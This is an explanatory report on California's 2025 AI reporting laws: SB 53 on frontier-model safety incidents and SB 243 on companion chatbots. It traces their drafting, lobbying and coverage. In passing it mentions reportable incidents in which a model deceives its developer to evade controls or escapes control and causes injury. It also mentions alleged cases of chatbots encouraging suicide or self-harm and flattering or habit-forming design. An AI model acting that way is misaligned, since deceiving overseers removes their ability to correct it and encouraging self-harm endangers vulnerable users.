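# California's two AI reporting laws of 2025: SB 53 on frontier safety incidents and SB 243 on companion chatbots

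## The two laws and the two offices that receive the reports

In autumn 2025, California enacted two laws that require artificial intelligence (AI) companies to report to the state. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident", such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, must report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. SB 243 applies to operators of companion chatbots, AI systems that people talk to as they might to a friend. Starting in July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to a crisis service, and describe its safeguards.

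SB 53 requires a report on each serious safety incident within days, while SB 243 requires a yearly figure and a description of company policy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws, two weeks apart.

### What each law does

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bases its definitions on the "foundation model", a model trained on broad data that can do many different tasks. The same model might write software, translate a letter and explain a chemistry problem. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced systems. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model.

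Incident reporting is a fairly small part of SB 53. Large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage in one incident). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers or violations, and it sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the state funds it.

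The legislature's findings cite the dangers of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the law would help the state "monitor, evaluate, and respond to critical safety incidents". Brookings, in *What is California’s AI safety law?*, describes SB 53 as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems, and one that relies on disclosure rather than direct limits on models' capabilities.

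Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, introduced SB 243, and Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. It also took effect on 1 January 2026, but operators do not start filing reports until 1 July 2027. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) explains that such chatbots often have names and personalities. The definition leaves out customer-service bots, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

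Padilla based his case for the bill on people whom chatbots had allegedly already harmed. Padilla's statement in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243* (2025) cites a Florida teenager who died by suicide after forming an attachment to a companion chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. The Forum also cites some evidence of benefit, a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using one companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts.

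SB 243 mainly requires operators to maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content. An operator without one may not let its chatbot engage with users. The protocol must include a crisis referral, a notice directing users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a suicide hotline or similar service. Operators must publish details of the protocol, disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. For users they know to be minors, operators must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

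In September 2026 Newsom signed another Padilla bill, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which deletes SB 243's rules for known minors and puts much broader child-safety duties in a new chapter. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page from a bill-tracking service, does not change the crisis referral and yearly report requirements. The deletion has no start date of its own, so by California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacement duties start on 1 July, which seems to leave a six-month gap.

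The two laws fall on opposite sides of a long-running argument among people who worry about AI. Some put present harms first because identifiable people are suffering them now. They see talk of future catastrophe as speculation that distracts lawmakers from those victims and perhaps flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful. Others put catastrophic risk first because an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond anyone's control could do more damage than all the present harms together, and a legislature that waits for victims may act too late. People on the two sides disagree partly about how likely the catastrophes are and partly about whether attention to one kind of harm crowds out attention to the other. California did pass bills on both in one session. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), from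 the California Governor's Office, lists SB 53 and SB 243 in the same package of 16 bills on child safety and technology.

### Cal OES and its cybersecurity center

Cal OES is the state's disaster agency. The Emergency Services Act establishes it within the governor's office, according to a bill digest from the California Legislature (2017). During a wildfire or an earthquake, it directs local, state and federal resources, and afterwards it handles the state's requests for federal disaster money. It also distributes grants, runs the state's much-delayed move to a digital 9-1-1 system, and carries out California's homeland security strategy. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists a proposed budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions for 2026–27. Of that money, $2.4 billion passes through the programs that manage grants and disaster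 funding.

Reports under SB 53 go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. Governor Jerry Brown ordered Cal OES to set up the center in August 2015. *Governor Brown Signs Executive Order to Bolster Cybersecurity* (California Governor's Office, 2015) explains that the order was a response to destructive cyberattacks and the damage they could do to the economy, infrastructure and privacy. The center normally shares information about cyber threats among government agencies, utilities, universities and other organizations, and responds to attacks. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page in the center's section of the Cal OES website, links to a portal that takes both incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents.

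The center is well suited to handle some SB 53 incidents, such as the theft of a model or a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. It is less obviously suited to handle a model that deceives its own developer or helps someone build a biological weapon. For those incidents, the wider agency may matter more, because Cal OES plans for hazards of every kind, including terrorism. It also oversees a second network, the State Threat Assessment System, which a State of California budget document describes as a way for local, state and federal agencies and private companies to share intelligence about criminal and terrorist activity.

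The governor proposed a small staff for the new work. His 2026–27 budget included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, and eight positions and $2.2 million for the state Department of Justice, whose head, the Attorney General, enforces the law. In March 2026 the Senate subcommittee's staff recommended holding both requests open. They also noted that the legislature's estimates had left out the cost to Cal OES because the amendments that gave the agency its role came late in the bill's passage.

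### The Office of Suicide Prevention

The other recipient, the Office of Suicide Prevention, is much younger and smaller and has a weaker legal footing. It goes back to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2112* (2020), which Newsom signed on 25 September of that year. The bill's findings call suicide a public health crisis and the second leading cause of death among people aged 10 to 24. Section 131300 of the Health and Safety Code, which the bill added, authorized the Department of Public Health to create the office but did not require it to. The section listed what the office might do "if established" and required the department to use existing staff and resources.

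Six months later, the California Department of Public Health's *Budget Change Proposal* (2021) still requested new money for five positions, at $780,235 a year. The department cited 4,490 suicides in California in 2018, 544 of them among people aged 10 to 24, and argued that no state office was responsible for coordinating prevention. It dates the creation of the Office of Suicide Prevention to July 2021.

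Before SB 243, the office had worked mainly on data, public campaigns and help for local agencies. The California Department of Public Health's *Year 3 Highlights* (2024) describes its work from July 2023 to June 2024. Staff published briefs on suicide trends and answered 20 requests for data. They launched a youth campaign, Never a Bother, whose advertisements appeared on screens and billboards about 290 million times in the first quarter. They also bought about 3,350 gun lockboxes for 37 tribal entities and 85,271 mental health kits for young people, but none of these activities involved supervising companies.

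In the 2021 proposal, the department distinguished "upstream" prevention, such as reducing stigma and building resilience, from "downstream" services, such as risk screening and crisis counseling. The new office was to concentrate on prevention, while a different department, Health Care Services, continued to support downstream services. Chatbot operators will send the office a count of referrals to crisis services, which fall in the downstream category. The office is still a partly suitable recipient, since it helped draft the state's plan for 988, the national crisis line, and the 2020 law expressly lets it receive data from private organizations. But under the department's own division of work, staff at Health Care Services might have more direct use for the count.

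SB 243 requires operators to report to the office and requires the office to post the data, but the department has no legal duty to keep the office open. Under section 131300, as quoted in GovBuddy's *AB 1956* (2026), the department "may establish" the office. The legislature reworded this authorization in August 2026, when it amended the section to add a focus on boys and young men, but did not turn it into a duty. This is probably not a practical danger, since the office has run since 2021 and lawmakers keep giving it tasks. Still, a department short of money could close the office without breaking section 131300, and SB 243 names no substitute.

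In August 2025, the department told the Assembly's appropriations committee, which was reviewing an earlier draft of SB 243, that existing staff could collect and publish the data.

### Incident reports and aggregate counts

An incident report under SB 53 describes one event. It gives the date, a short plain statement of what happened, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A reader can act on such a report by calling the company, warning a utility, or asking whether another developer has the same problem.

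An aggregate count gives only the number of events in a period. If an operator reports 10,000 crisis referrals for 2026, the reader learns nothing about any individual referral, such as what the user wrote or what the chatbot said next. However, the count does not identify anyone, and SB 243 bars operators from including personal information about users, which is especially important when the subject is suicidal thoughts. Counts can also show patterns that no single case would, such as a sharp rise from one year to the next, if the operator used the same method in both years.

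The Office of Suicide Prevention already works with both totals and reports of individual cases. It bases its trend briefs on totals. It also has a pilot program in ten counties for quickly reporting youth suicides and suicide attempts, so that help can reach the school or community where one has just happened, which a yearly total would not make possible.

Incident reports can be added up, and SB 53 requires Cal OES to do roughly this each year from 2027, in an anonymized summary. The individual incidents can't be recovered from a total. The two duties also differ when there is nothing to report. A chatbot operator must file every year, even if the number is zero, while a frontier developer with no incidents files no incident report. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish that developer from one that failed to notice an incident.

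| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Operators of companion chatbot platforms |
| Trigger | Discovery of a critical safety incident | The calendar, whatever has happened |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly from 1 July 2027, with the count for the preceding calendar year |
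| Recipient | Cal OES (24-hour warnings may go to another authority, such as the police) | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Publicity | Reports exempt from the public records law; anonymized yearly summary to the Legislature and governor | The office posts data from the reports on its website |
| Enforcer | Attorney General, through civil penalties on large frontier developers | No agency named; people injured by a violation may sue |

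## How the two reporting duties were drafted

Both reporting duties changed considerably before Newsom signed the bills. In July 2025, SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General. SB 243 would have required chatbot operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot raised the subject. Lawmakers rewrote the SB 243 clause on September 4 and the SB 53 clause on September 5, just before the legislative session ended. The governor's office took part in both rewrites.

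### SB 1047 and the governor's working group

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a failed 2024 bill by Wiener that would have regulated frontier developers directly. According to a July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the earlier bill covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have required outside audits, prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set up a Board of Frontier Models to write further rules. If a model caused deaths or other serious harm, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

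Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

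To gather that evidence, he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no bill but argued for a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others have some way to check.

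One of those means was adverse event reporting, in which companies notify an authority when a product causes harm or nearly does. The working group recommended making reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users because it thought this would produce the most evidence. A letter from SB 53's supporters, reprinted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), quotes the recommendation. SB 53 adopted both parts, requiring developers to report incidents and allowing the public to do so.

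The working group advised lawmakers deciding which harms to cover to look at marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. Wiener and his supporters quoted the report on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and SB 53's reporting duty follows that list fairly closely. But the marginal-risk test doesn't obviously exclude chatbot-linked suicides, because a search engine can't carry on months of affectionate conversation with a lonely teenager. Limiting SB 53 to catastrophes therefore seems to have been Wiener's choice, carried over from SB 1047, rather than a requirement of the test.

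### SB 53 in July

The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, when the bill dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute and did not yet include the reporting duty. Senator Scott Wiener added the duty in July, three weeks after the working group's report. Under the version described in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, developers would report the most critical incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days.

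The July draft of SB 53 listed four kinds of incident. The first was any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. The others were harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that caused injury or financial damage, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. A catastrophic risk was one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

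On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee amended SB 53 to require developers to alert law enforcement to an imminent threat within 24 hours and the Attorney General to publish a yearly anonymized summary of reports. Developers would also have to undergo annual outside audits from 2030. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue.

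### The rewrite of 5 September

By the time SB 53 returned to the same committee on 11 September, much of this had changed.

| | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 on 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophic risk | More than 100, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50, from one incident |
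| Stolen or altered model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test | Reportable outside a test if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarized for Cal OES in confidence |
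| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists in its September analysis 13 ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Besides the cuts in the table, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose to $500 million. The committee does not say which opponents prompted which cuts. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

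Critics of the bill mostly took their complaints privately to Wiener's office, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They said the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. The worry about trade secrets probably explains why internal risk assessments became confidential. It is less clear who wanted thefts of model weights to be reportable only if someone was hurt. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that in November Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

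The governor's staff took part in negotiating the September amendments to SB 53. In CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says he worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, also said they resulted from negotiations with the administration. This is a little surprising because Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, had complained that it focused only on the largest models, yet the amendments removed smaller models from all of SB 53 except its whistleblower protections.

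The recipient of incident reports under SB 53 changed on 5 September. In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee had still based its cost estimate on the Department of Justice collecting and reviewing the reports. The Senate's analysts list reporting to Cal OES among the 5 September amendments. The 50-person threshold was probably added at the same time, but California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025) shows that the Assembly also amended the bill on 2 September, so the threshold may date from then.

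Neither Wiener nor the committee publicly explained either change. The committee's September analysis describes the two new provisions but not the reasons for them. At the hearing, Wiener mentioned Cal OES only as the place where companies would send their confidential risk assessments.

The reports may have been redirected to Cal OES because it already ran a cybersecurity center, which the final Senate analysis mentions in its summary of existing law. Cost seems a less likely reason. The Department of Justice had told lawmakers that it needed eight new positions and about $2 million a year, and could not carry out the bill without new money. But the governor's later budget proposed just as many positions for the department, as well as new staff for Cal OES, so the change doesn't seem to have saved money. The change also moved the reports from a separately elected official to an agency inside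 the governor's own office. That may have mattered too, since the governor's staff were negotiating the text, but there is no direct evidence of it.

The 50-person threshold made the bill broader, while nearly every other amendment made it narrower, and may have been a concession to the bill's supporters. But the same rewrite removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so all the harm must now come from a single incident. An attack that injures 60 people at once can meet the September definition but not the July one. A model that harmed 150 people one at a time might have met the July definition, if the other conditions were satisfied, but would probably fall outside the final law.

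Suicides linked to chatbots, which happen one at a time, came up at the hearing. Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener for the worst case that the bill might prevent. He talked about weapons of mass destruction and attacks on banks or the power grid, then mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves. He said such a death was "catastrophic for that family" but "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions, and nobody at the hearing asked him to clarify.

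### The counts that SB 243 lost

Sewell Setzer III, the Florida teenager whose death Senator Steve Padilla cited, was 14. According to Padilla, Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, joined him at a press conference to call for the bill and testified at several hearings. The California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of the bill's July version describes two other cases. A Belgian father of two took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot that encouraged him to do so. In Texas, a 17-year-old with autism withdrew from his family after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature when the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, became public in August 2025.

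SB 243 included a reporting duty from the start. When Common Sense Media (2025), a child-advocacy group, endorsed the bill in February, it noted that operators would have to report instances of harm. The July version required operators to report each year how many times they detected suicidal ideation in users and how many times a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. It also required regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary of the results. An operator could have had a high first count because many troubled people used its product. The second count measured the chatbot's own behavior, and the audits would have given outsiders some reason to trust both counts.

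The amendments of 4 September removed both counts and the audits. Instead, operators would report how many crisis referrals they had issued, a figure that leaves out conversations where the chatbot missed the warning signs. They would also describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation, and reporting would not begin until July 2027.

Before these cuts, a coalition led by TechNet, which represents large technology companies, argued that the reporting and audit requirements would add significant costs for general-purpose models without making users much safer. In a staff analysis of 15 July, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary (2025) also warned that the two counts might violate the First Amendment. It cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media platforms to report how they defined and moderated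 categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court treated this as compelled speech about controversial content, which the state can rarely justify.

The committee saw differences that favored SB 243, since its duty was narrower and preventing suicide was clearly a compelling purpose. Even so, the bill would have made companies identify and count a particular kind of speech, and Padilla told the committee he was interested in refining the clause.

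The constitutional argument is probably why the final law counts referrals. Referrals are the operator's own actions, so counting them looks more like ordinary business record-keeping than like classifying users' speech. This only partly solves the problem, because operators must still recognize suicidal statements before they can issue a referral. The new requirement to describe protocols may even have made the law more like the one challenged in *X Corp.*, where the court objected to forcing a platform to disclose its policies on speech. The constitutional argument does not explain why the audits were dropped, since the committee did not question them on those grounds. The industry's complaint about cost is a more likely reason.

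The September amendments also removed the July bill's requirement that operators take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging heavier use or offering rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can make a product habit-forming. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, called this requirement an unconstitutional restriction on speech. The amendments exempted some video games and smart speakers, and required reminders every three hours only for users known to be minors.

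TechNet's coalition asked lawmakers to remove injured users' right to sue and leave enforcement to a single body, such as the Attorney General. Padilla kept the right to sue. If he had instead left enforcement to the Attorney General, the same office would enforce both SB 53 and SB 243.

Padilla defended what was left of the reporting duty. In the news story *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*, he said yearly referral figures would show how common the problem was before someone came to harm.

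### The child-safety groups and AB 1064

SB 243 had eight registered supporters in mid-July. By 10 September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed three: the California State Association of Psychiatrists, the National AI Youth Council and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. The psychiatrists may not have known about the amendments. In their letter in the same analysis, they praised a count of suicidal ideation among minors as "of particular importance", although it was no longer in the bill.

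Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight California and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 days before the final votes. Haworth (2025), in *SB 243 Remove Support*, wrote for Tech Oversight that the amendments had reduced the bill to "little more than value signaling". Tech Oversight objected specifically to the loss of the audits and the wait until 2027 for reports, according to a fuller text of the letter in a September analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reported that the pediatricians feared parents would think their children were protected when they weren't. Mothers Against Media Addiction also withdrew its support and blamed "dirty tricks" by technology lobbyists.

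CCIA moved the other way, from opposing SB 243 to supporting the amended bill as a way to protect children without an overbroad ban on AI products, according to CalMatters (2025). The Chamber of Progress also praised the amended bill. TechNet still had concerns, and the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition, asked Newsom to veto it. Two people briefed on the discussions told Lima-Strong that Padilla's side had consulted the governor's office on the amendments. Padilla confirmed that the two sides had been working together and argued that a bill protects nobody unless the governor signs it.

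The groups that left SB 243 put their effort into AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote and Common Sense Media sponsored. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the first version would have required developers to classify their systems by potential harm to children, with stricter rules for high-risk ones. Developers would also have needed parents' written consent before training a model on a child's personal information. The final version focused on companion chatbots. Companies could not offer one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges.

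SB 243 required a safety protocol and some disclosure, while AB 1064 would have kept unsafe products away from children altogether. Opponents said AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot would cover most AI tools, including those used in schools. CCIA also objected to "subjective" standards, such as a rule against chatbots that prioritize validating a user's beliefs over accuracy. In the three months before late September, the American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital ads about California politics, over two dozen of them aimed at AB 1064.

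Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October, the day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, quoted in Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025), he supported the bill's aim but warned that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He added that young people could not prepare for a world full of AI if the state kept them from using it. His warning about a ban has some force, since it is hard to show that a chatbot that can discuss almost anything could not foreseeably say something harmful. Bauer-Kahan accused Newsom of siding with "Big Tech" over bereaved families. Common Sense Media blamed a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

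Newsom could have signed both chatbot bills. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had voted for each other's measures and hoped he would. Attorney General Rob Bonta also backed AB 1064. But Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept some products off the market, and signed SB 243, which relied more on disclosure. He had made a similar choice when he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

### Why there were two duties

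SB 53 and SB 243 shared several supporters and opponents. Four of SB 243's eight supporters in July also backed SB 53, including Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California. Three of SB 243's five registered opponents, TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed SB 53. Wiener voted for SB 243, and Padilla voted for SB 53.

SB 53 had three outside sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Many of its other supporters were AI safety groups, and Anthropic, a frontier developer, also backed it. Padilla introduced SB 243 without an outside sponsor, and pediatricians and psychiatrists supported it early on.

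The two bills also passed through many of the same committees. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved both on 8 April 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee approved both on 23 May. But SB 53 did not yet contain a reporting duty, so senators could not compare the two duties. The bills' committees differed only in the Senate, where SB 243 also went to Health and SB 53 to Governmental Organization. The first real opportunity to consider the two duties together came in July, when Bauer-Kahan's privacy committee in the Assembly handled both bills. By then, SB 243 named the Office of Suicide Prevention as the recipient of its reports.

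There is no sign that anyone tried to coordinate the two reporting duties. The final Senate analysis of SB 53 lists only SB 1047 as a related bill. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 243 compares it with other bills about bots that pose as people and does not mention SB 53. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener brought up chatbot suicides, but no one suggested that reports under the two bills go to the same recipient or use a common form.

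The split therefore seems to have arisen because two senators were working on different problems and each chose a recipient to suit his own bill. If anyone deliberately kept the duties apart, it was probably someone in the governor's office, which was negotiating over both bills that September, but Newsom's staff have not publicly described such a decision.

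## Which companies must report

SB 53 covers companies that use a very large amount of computing power to train an AI model. SB 243 covers anyone who offers Californians a companion chatbot, whatever the size of the company or model. Some companies fall under both laws. Some very capable models fall outside SB 53, including most of those Anthropic released in 2026, because they used less computing power than the law's threshold.

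### Computing power and revenue under SB 53

A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and 10,000 such chips would take almost four months. Under SB 53, a developer must count the original training run and any later training that changes the model, including fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

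The total doesn't seem to include the computing a company uses for earlier experiments or to generate artificial training data, since the text mentions neither.

To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, but it doesn't have to release its model. A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore probably doesn't qualify. The definition has no end date, so a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer.

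The $500 million revenue threshold for large developers applies to the combined revenue of the developer and any company that controls it, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Revenue from all sources counts, not just AI, so a small laboratory owned by a big retailer would count as a large developer. Money raised from investors is not revenue, and a startup that had raised billions but sold almost nothing would fall below the threshold.

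SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and prohibits all of them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But most of the law's duties, including sending Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use of their models, apply only to large developers, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

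A smaller frontier developer must therefore tell Cal OES if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt, but it does not have to send any earlier assessment of that danger. The law's fines also apply only to large developers. According to the legislature's findings, lawmakers wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a company with little revenue can still be at the frontier, and the revenue threshold exempts it from the assessments and fines too.

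### What counts as a companion chatbot

SB 243 has no threshold for computing power, revenue or number of users. An operator could be a multinational company or a student who has put an app online. Under its definition, a companion chatbot must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The word "capable" makes the definition broad, because a company doesn't have to design or advertise its product as a companion.

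The first exception is for bots "used only for" customer service, a company's operations, technical assistance, internal research, or productivity and analysis related to source information. An airline's rebooking assistant would normally qualify. The second is for video-game characters that can discuss only the game. A character that could talk about the player's depression would not qualify. The third is for stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that brings up troubles its owner mentioned the day before would probably not qualify.

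General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT don't fit easily into any of these exceptions. Many people use ChatGPT for office work, but the first exception requires that a bot have no other use. *AB 1988* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of a later chatbot bill, concludes that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots. It notes that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, remember earlier chats and can be highly flattering. It also quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's announcement that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". The analysis does not bind courts and dates from six months after SB 243 became law, but it follows the statute's wording closely.

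The same analysis also gives a narrower reading of SB 243, in which it applies only to platforms that offer more than one chatbot. The statute defines a platform as one that lets a user engage with "companion chatbots", in the plural, but California's codes generally treat the plural as including the singular. It is also hard to see why lawmakers would have wanted to exempt an app with a single, very engaging character. ChatGPT might be covered even under the narrower reading, since OpenAI also offers customized versions of it in an online store.

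Industry groups argue that SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot is too broad. AB 1988, which would require chatbots to pause after repeated signs of a crisis, borrowed that definition. In April 2026 the California Broadband & Video Association asked lawmakers to use New York's instead, which covers software that a company has designed, marketed or optimized to simulate a lasting relationship. The software must also remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a conversation about the user's personal life. The association argued that New York's wording would separate risky companions from ordinary productivity tools.

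A narrower definition would give companies more certainty. SB 243 assigns no agency to decide who is covered, so a company that guesses wrong may find out only when an injured user sues it. But New York's wording could exclude some of the products most often linked to suicides. The committee's analysis lists 11 cases in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged or contributed to self-harm or suicide, and seven involved ChatGPT or Gemini. That may be partly because so many people use those two products, and most of the cases rest on allegations. Still, a law meant to prevent suicides should probably cover general-purpose assistants, especially since the reporting duty is fairly light.

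### Four kinds of company

| Company | Reports under SB 53 | Reports under SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory with a consumer chatbot | Incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use | Yearly, if the chatbot meets the definition |
| Small companion app built on another company's model | None | Yearly |
| Frontier developer with no consumer product | Incidents; summaries of risk from internal use only if its revenue exceeds $500 million | None |
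| Developer whose models all used less than 10^26 operations | None | Yearly, if it operates a companion chatbot |

A large laboratory such as OpenAI would probably report under both laws, but SB 53's duty to report incidents applies to particular models, while SB 243's duty applies to the chatbot service. If the laboratory ran its free chatbot on a model below SB 53's threshold, it would still have to count crisis referrals but would not have to tell Cal OES if it lost control of that model.

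The maker of the small companion app must file the yearly report under SB 243, even though another company's model generates the replies. This applies even if the maker has only a few employees and knows little about how the model works. The model's developer has no duty under SB 243 unless it also offers its own companion chatbot platform. The app's maker has no duty under SB 53, but it can use the public reporting channel if it learns of a critical safety incident.

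A frontier developer with no consumer product might sell only to businesses, or use its model only for its own research. For example, a startup with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue might use its frontier model to develop the next one. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but not send Cal OES any summary of risk from internal use. This exemption is probably the weakest point of the revenue threshold, because nearly all of that company's risk would come from internal use.

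A company whose models all fall below the computing threshold has no duties under SB 53, however capable the models are. If the company also has a frontier model, SB 53 encourages but does not require it to report critical safety incidents involving its other models. However, every kind of critical safety incident in the law involves a frontier model, so read literally, an incident involving any other model can't be one. The legislature presumably meant events that would qualify if the model were a frontier model, but a company could easily justify not reporting them.

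### Anthropic's evidence on training compute

When Newsom signed SB 53, the law seemed likely to cover more models each year. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) noted that better computing technology and continued investment could push more models over the threshold.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid improvement in algorithms, which lets a company get more capability from the same computing power.

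*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the two totals seem to cover nearly the same things. They could still differ for a model that Anthropic built by continuing to train an older one, because the law would also count the operations used to train the older model.

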